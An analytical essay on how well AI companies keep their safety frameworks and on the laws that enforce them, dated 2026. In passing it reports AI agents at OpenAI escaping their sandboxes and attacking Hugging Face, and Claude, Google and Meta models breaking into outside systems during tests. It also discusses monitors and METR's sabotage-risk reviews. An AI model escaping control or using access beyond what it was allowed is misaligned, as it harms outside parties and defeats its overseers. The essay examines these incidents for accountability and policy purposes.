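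Even in September, OpenAI was slow to stop the run by its own standard. Since August, it has expected staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, though OpenAI may have classed that alert as less severe.

Overall, events explain the summer halts better than the frameworks do. The most favourable case for the frameworks is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after pre-release tests found a problem. But the decision came two months after the attack, when releasing a disobedient model would have been unusually embarrassing.

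### Evidence that would separate the two

A halt after a public disaster is weak evidence, because a company would probably stop whether its framework had prepared it or it was only responding to pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prepared company halts after 90% of public incidents and a company that responds only to pressure halts after 80%. Someone who began with even odds and then saw a halt would put the chance that the company was prepared at:

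0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

A halt over a problem that nobody outside the company knew about would be stronger evidence that the company is prepared. If prepared companies halt in 40% of such cases and other companies in 10%, one such halt raises the chance that a company is prepared from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

Anthropic discarded three days of training in February, though no threshold triggered the decision. But it chose to reveal this in August, in a post defending its safety work, and companies are more likely to disclose halts that make them look careful. A complete log of halts, including proposed halts that managers refused, would be much better evidence.

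The Korea Times reports that models from Google and Meta also penetrated other companies' systems during tests. If all four developers published the time between their first warning and their decision to stop, outsiders could see whether those with stricter frameworks stopped sooner. The sample would be small, but a difference between hours and weeks would still be useful to know.

Even a fast stop would not show whether the framework was responsible. To find out, an investigator would need budget requests and hiring records, to see whether staff cited the framework to justify the monitors, and messages from July, to see whether anyone used it to argue for a halt. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have already examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic plans to work with METR on a review of its own incidents. Reviewers with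 that kind of access could also ask who first wanted to stop, when, and what rule they cited.

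## Promises kept and broken, and how outsiders find out

Outsiders can seldom learn why a company stopped a training run, but they can compare some of its promises with what it later published. One large comparison covers eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023, shortly before the first risk frameworks appeared. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish their models' limitations. The White House set up no system for checking whether they did.

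### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "advancing privacy".

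The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The July signers had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the commitments better matched the July signers' existing practices. Inflection's score fits this explanation. It signed in July but scored 36.7%, and it wasn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. The other six July signers were all members and averaged 74.4%. Inflection is only one case, but signing alone doesn't seem to have produced a high score.

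Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but eleven zeros and no full marks can't produce an average above 20.8%, so the 17% in the abstract must be the right figure.)

Almost every risk framework relies on weight security, but a score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of it. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and the signatories had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but they point out that for each indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without helping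 attackers.

The method can also make companies look better than they are. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they don't make models that produce any.

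All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, which brings no obvious sales. This suggests that companies most reliably keep the promises that burden them least. The researchers recommend that companies report within about six months what they did for each commitment and how that differs from what they would otherwise have done, to show whether the pledge changed anything.

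### Breaking the wording and raising the risk

Risk frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, so breaches should be easier to identify. But a breach of a framework's wording may not make anyone less safe, and a company can create serious danger without clearly breaking a rule.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used one set of tests that was not designed to establish the required safety buffer.

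Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to believe for the three days, which the teams used to improve the tests, but it is less reassuring for the missing techniques, because the company's confidence in its models rested partly on those tests.

Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the testing interval to six months. This may have led to better tests, as Anthropic intended, but it also meant that a much longer delay would no longer count as a breach. The company concluded from its review that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and more flexible policies, which reduce the number of breaches whether or not they reduce the risk.

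The table compares these lapses with others from the same period.

| Lapse | Did it break the wording? | Did it raise the risk? | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished tests three days late, 2024 | Yes | Hardly | Anthropic's own review |
| Anthropic left basic techniques out of some tests, 2024 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Possibly | Anthropic's own review |
| Six companies missed the Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing a framework, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Anyone could see that the documents were missing |
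| xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, 2025 | Yes, since xAI had promised to share evaluation results | Unclear | Anyone could see that the card was missing |
| Anthropic ran no bioweapon filters on contractors' platforms, 2025–26 | Apparently | Yes | Anthropic's Risk Report |
| OpenAI ran cyber evaluations without switching on its monitors, 2026 | Not clearly | Yes | The attack on Hugging Face |

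Outsiders can easily spot a missing document, but they can't easily tell how much its absence matters. xAI may have tested Grok 4 carefully and not published the results, or it may have had few to publish. A missing system card mainly deprives outsiders of the evidence they would need to find more serious breaches.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the missing bioweapon filters led Anthropic to retroactively raise its rating of the risk from better-known biological and chemical weapons, though no higher than "low". Anthropic therefore now considers the rating that people had relied on too favourable. It hadn't misled them deliberately, because it didn't know about the gap either.

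The OpenAI case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to control these companies by checking compliance. An auditor who checked OpenAI's framework line by line in the spring of 2026 might have found nothing wrong with the evaluations, because the framework didn't clearly cover them. A company can also be accused of a violation when no harm is known. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke California law with GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a requirement means, and nobody has pointed to a resulting accident.

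### What each checker can see

Most of these lapses became public because the company disclosed them or because they caused visible damage. Outsiders can learn of a breach in several other ways, which differ in how much the checker sees and how much the company controls what the public hears.

| Source of information | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who can withhold or redact |
|---|---|---|---|
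| System cards and Risk Reports | Whatever the company's staff can find | The company | The company |
| Staff complaints | Whatever employees come across in their work | The company | The company, unless an employee speaks publicly |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Evidence of whether staff followed the main procedures | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic, as the client |
| Outside scoring | Public documents | The researchers' own funders | Nobody edits the scores, but the company chooses what to publish |
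| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The internal report, and sometimes other data and staff interviews | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR's donors | Anthropic, for a few types of information |

The compliance review covers only procedure, so it could catch late tests and missing approvals. Anthropic's public log of policy changes, which runs to late May 2026, doesn't include the results of any such review. The shortfalls listed there come from the company's own review in 2024.

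### Companies reporting on themselves

A company's own reports can be surprisingly frank. Mowshowitz was sceptical when Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, but after reading the August edition he admitted he had been wrong. He found a lot of new information in it, some alarming, that Anthropic hadn't been obliged to reveal. His praise came with the condition that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment. Claude may well have found mistakes, but it is far from an independent reviewer.

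Companies also describe their lapses in less formal settings. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed his complaints about the company. One complaint concerned a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had written that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. No framework regulates such letters, though members of Congress are more likely to read one than a 186-page Risk Report.

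Employees see much that never appears in a report. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option should help, because an employee who is unsure what a rule means may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it. But these channels alert managers or directors to a problem, and the public usually hears about it only if someone leaves.

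David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a public statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that the problem went deeper than specific rules or laws to the companies' culture. He had been the lead writer of Astra's system card, which Mowshowitz thought was full of warnings for anyone prepared to see them. If so, the card disclosed problems as intended, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The risks may have been acceptable, but disclosing them was not enough to establish that.

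Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its published list of safety goals, is another case of a company assessing its own progress. Anthropic published the first goals in February 2026 and announced on 2 April that it had met two of them by launching its planned "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

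These early successes are weak evidence of progress. A company can launch a research project by assigning some people and money to it, and outsiders can't read the internal report. Anthropic also met both goals within about five weeks, so the work was probably well advanced when it set the goals. The goal for finding jailbreaks was better because it had a fixed standard that Anthropic could have missed despite trying hard.

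Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change its goals whenever it likes. Replacing a completed goal with more detailed ones seems like an improvement, but a company could also set ten goals, meet six, quietly drop the other four, and truthfully say that it has met every goal on its list. To notice this, readers would need to keep the old versions and check for missing goals.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

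METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since October 2025. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered an unredacted version of the assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have helped in some places.

METR was more critical in May. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it said Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) also prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. A reviewer with no formal power can apparently get a company to improve its argument, although Anthropic had already been using the model for months by then.

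METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report, including one on misalignment on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

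Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments, without altering their conclusions. Still, the right to veto can distort what the public learns, because readers see the reviews a company allowed and might never find out about one it blocked.

The second review, published on 5 November, covered automated research and drew on much more evidence, gathered during METR's eleven-week investigation inside the company. In it, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low but doubted that Anthropic's models were still below the research threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

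The difference between the public and private versions shows what METR meant. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

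Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But the threshold in its policy was a factor of two, and whether the company had reached it was a borderline judgement. Because of the omission, readers of the public version would reasonably have assumed the company was fairly sure it hadn't reached the threshold.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. Competition is a good reason to hide research methods, but it doesn't explain why the August report left out Anthropic's own doubt about the threshold, since disclosing that would have helped competitors very little.

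The redactions matter more in this case than they did in early 2026, when METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November it couldn't say the same, but it could describe much of the missing material in general terms, so readers at least knew how much they were relying on METR's word.

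METR's access did change what outsiders could conclude about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and researchers who score companies from public documents couldn't have detected the acceleration at all.

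METR doesn't charge the companies for this work and is funded by donations, but it receives model access and tokens (the units in which developers measure model use), which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has some reason not to offend it. METR's published criticism suggests that this hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't see what it might have said if its access didn't depend on goodwill.

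### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on much better terms, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access".

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic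 removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

This goes well beyond the terms of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But neither that review nor the November one came from the new arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and McCandlish said the work on acceleration was also separate. METR's autumn reviews therefore can't show what its embedded staff will find or how Anthropic will treat their conclusions.

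Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR is so far the only organisation at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

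Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR's financial independence is clearer than its operational independence, since it uses tokens from AI companies in its own work.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to stationing government inspectors in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

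Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions in three months and five of them break its policy. If six evaluators have time to examine 30 decisions chosen at random, they have about a 56% chance of finding at least one breach, but only a 15% chance of finding any particular breach. Over a year, they would probably learn whether breaches were common, but they could easily miss the decision that mattered most.

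Tips from employees can help evaluators decide what to examine, so they don't have to choose at random. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, and one tip about a bad decision could be more useful than hundreds of hours of reading. This gives staff an alternative to complaining internally or resigning. Its value depends on whether employees believe they can speak freely, which METR could ask them in confidence.

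OpenAI took longer, announcing its embedded assessors in November, and has apparently offered them less access than Altman promised. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord in September, but the companies agreed only to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that commitment with reviewers who read a prepared report and never speak to the staff.

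## When law turns a company's own framework into a duty

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own risk framework may also be breaking California law. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws about similar documents. Older laws on deceptive claims, negligence and the sale of shares can also give a safety promise legal consequences. These laws differ in who can bring a case, what counts as a breach and how much a breach costs.

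### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

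According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer can be penalized for four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, so a watchdog group that spots a breach can complain to that office but can't seek the penalty itself.

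The law lists topics that a framework must address, such as how the company sets thresholds and manages the risk from internal use, but lets the company decide how to address them. Developers must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation. A company could therefore loosen a rule up to 30 days before telling the public. Anthropic's policy is stricter and commits the company to publishing changes no later than the day they take effect.

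Some duties apply regardless of what a company's framework says. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* counts a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards as one such incident. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, so the state may learn of breaches that outsiders couldn't see.

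The fine is small for companies of this size. A hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, about every 26 minutes. If following its framework would delay a product and cost it $50 million in sales, it would save $49 million by breaking the rule and paying the penalty, even if it were certain to get caught. The law can still deter such a company through the embarrassment of a lawsuit or the caution of its own lawyers.

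### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how contentious this requirement has been. California's legislators added a similar one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Both states ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed, while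 those that passed mostly copied what companies already did.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they pose to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission enforces these requirements, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

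| Law | Start | What it fixes in advance | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Topics the framework must address | Optional, with disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Topics the framework must address | Optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty from 2028 | Topics the framework must address | Required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Fines since August 2026 | Risks to cover, and standards for assessing and reducing them | Not required by the Act itself |

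The American laws mainly hold a company to the commitments in its own framework, while the EU sets more of the framework's content. Under the Code, a developer must define measurable risk tiers, explain what would make a risk acceptable and leave a safety margin, although it still chooses the tiers.

The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the Code is the most likely reason that one of its documents covers manipulation again. This is some evidence that a law setting minimum content for frameworks can change which risks a company promises to look for.

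### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two developers each start using 100 new models internally in a year. The first has promised to complete a safety review of each model within 24 hours. It completes 95 reviews on time and is one day late on the other five. The second has promised to review models "where appropriate". It reviews 60 and decides that the other 40 don't need a review.

If each late review counts as a violation, the first company could owe California up to $5 million, while the second owes nothing even though it did much less. The second company's lawyers would be right to advise against copying the first company's wording.

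SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to make precise promises in its framework, but no riskier to make vague ones. Before 2026, a company that broke its own demanding rule risked criticism. Now it also risks a penalty, and the law doesn't reward it for having been ambitious. Customers, recruits and researchers who rate the frameworks may still prefer precise rules, but that incentive existed before the law.

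Auditors can't fully solve this problem. An auditor who checks compliance with "where appropriate" has to accept almost any decision the company can explain. Legal minimums for a framework's content help more, because a legislature or regulator can write the 24-hour rule itself and apply it to both companies.

Regulators can also interpret a promise according to its purpose. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that because AI changes so quickly, the EU's Code calls for commitments to be interpreted with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer in Europe that skipped 40 reviews would then have to explain why doing so served that aim.

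### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind, and says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the omission is serious, because both companies' worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

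Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. He thinks companies such as xAI or Meta could do the same with any risk report a law might require.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied to Calvin by defending the compliance framework and the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

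A more specific reason for having two documents is that SB 53 covers far smaller catastrophes than Anthropic's policy does, so Anthropic had to write something extra. According to CSIS, every current American state bill on frontier models also covers cyberattacks, which the policy leaves out. But Anthropic could have added the missing risks and still made its stricter promises part of the legal framework.

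Flexibility is a better argument for keeping the stricter promises voluntary. Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July, and a company that has to defend every sentence in court may stop writing ambitious ones. On this view, the compliance framework protects the voluntary policy from legal risk. But California may not be able to enforce the promises the public has heard most about. The arrangement also didn't stop Anthropic from loosening the voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

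To close the gap, legislators would do better to require specific provisions on internal deployment, which a company couldn't avoid by starting a second document. They could also close it by treating everything a developer publishes about catastrophic risk as part of its framework, but that would make every extra promise legally risky.

### The accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had released the coding model without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required.

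Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to the safety report it released with the disputed model, where it clarified that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A court might accept that OpenAI had always meant this, but other developers could use the same method to narrow a rule at the last moment.

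Reading the rule by its purpose wouldn't necessarily favour the Midas Project. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The framework has no threshold for long-range autonomy, so someone would have to judge whether this qualifies.

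In July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, a level that calls for safeguards before development can continue. This would be a hard case to win under SB 53 because OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI decide whether a model meets that definition, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company should have decided differently.

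The Midas Project's September complaint is much simpler. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assess every new model on the four risks and assign a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its Preparedness Framework.

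That answer doesn't explain the missing tiers, and the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control to replace them. The maximum penalty is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. OpenAI exposed itself legally by making a promise that anyone could check by opening a system card. If it had promised only to consider the four risks, it would have avoided the accusation entirely.

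California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since taken action against OpenAI, though not clearly over any of these complaints. At the end of September he subpoenaed the company in a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The title of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. By early December, California didn't appear to have announced a penalty against anyone for breaking their own framework.

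### Consumer protection and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements to customers. It has no special rules for AI. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left safeguards off the models it was testing and missed signs that its agents had escaped.

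For this part of the case, a framework is like any other public statement that can be false, whether or not the company chose it as its official framework under SB 53. A second document therefore offers less protection here. But companies still have an incentive to be vague, because a company that never claimed to monitor its experiments can't mislead anyone about how well it monitors them.

The public nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns what OpenAI did. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs the social value of the tests. If the court agrees, OpenAI could lose even if it had made no promises.

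The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. With two named defendants, the total would be about $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 or so times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents as a violation. If the court instead counted each misled customer, a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

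An injunction, an order to change how the company works, could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every experiment, its executives couldn't rewrite the order as they can a framework, and they would risk punishment for contempt if they ignored it. No court has ruled on the allegations, so that outcome may be a long way off.

### Negligence and securities law

A person or business harmed by an AI system can sue the system's developer for negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The plaintiff can use the developer's own framework as evidence of which dangers the company knew about and which precautions it thought sensible, though the framework doesn't settle what reasonable care is.

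Anyone arguing that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face could cite the company's 2025 framework, which includes a warning about sandbox escapes. Bonta already makes a similar argument in his case, where his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

Damages can far exceed $1 million, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a pandemic that did $20 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5% of the harm. Its owners would have too little reason to prevent the other 95%, and many victims would get nothing. Negligence claims also usually require that somebody has already been hurt.

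Securities law, which protects investors from misleading statements, now applies to Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic described the policy in the prospectus for its share sale and amended the passage on its AI research threshold twice in November. Under American law, investors who buy newly issued shares can recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. For a listed company's later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

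Anthropic sold its shares at $83, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If investors learned that an important safety claim in the prospectus was false and the price fell to $60, those who had bought at the offering price could claim up to $23 a share. For 100 million shares, Anthropic might owe up to $2.3 billion. This potential liability gives its lawyers a much stronger reason than SB 53 does to check what the company writes about its safeguards.

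A duty to describe risks truthfully to investors doesn't give companies a reason to improve their safeguards. A company that tells investors plainly that its models might escape, and that it may proceed anyway, has probably met that duty. Investors can sue if a company misrepresents a risk, but the people exposed to the risk may not be investors.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers some of the same subjects but lacks this legal force. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

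The accord's provisions on outside audits go further than SB 53's, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the accord, and no statute defines a breach. A company could still face a deception claim if it told customers or investors that it had an independent auditor when it didn't, but it would face few consequences if it stopped talking about the accord.

The American government has sometimes been willing to compel AI companies. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But an executive order that same month made it voluntary for companies to give the government access to models before release.

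### The rules that the companies want

Amodei published an outline of possible legislation on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers:

1. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
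2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, under an arrangement modelled on banking supervision.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
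5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and developers couldn't train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

Unlike SB 53, this would let the government stop a project, and the company would no longer write the rule or decide whether it had met the threshold. A vague framework would therefore protect the company much less. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law, and states to stay free to set stricter rules in most areas. But he doesn't propose any values for the thresholds, so the hardest decisions still have to be made.

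OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for shared standards that would limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a capability threshold. InfoCom points out that the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Until someone answers those questions, the proposal is closer to the White House accord than to a law.

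OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the whole text a probability of *P*, the perplexity is:

*P*^(−1/*N*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and covers a wide range of abilities, but it is hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models both give a text a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The first model splits the text into 100 tokens, so its perplexity is 100. The second splits it into 200 shorter tokens, so its perplexity is 10. They predict the text equally well, but a threshold of 50 would separate them. A standard could avoid this particular problem by measuring per character.

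Other problems would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare across developers and doesn't register gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its score stayed the same. OpenAI has published the trend in its own scores, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check.

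### The objections

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's plan spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He also thinks that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let incumbents shut out newcomers. Amodei's exemption for smaller developers reduces this problem, though a newcomer would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Le Pogam's complaint about officials is a good reason to give companies a right of appeal and to require regulators to publish their reasons.

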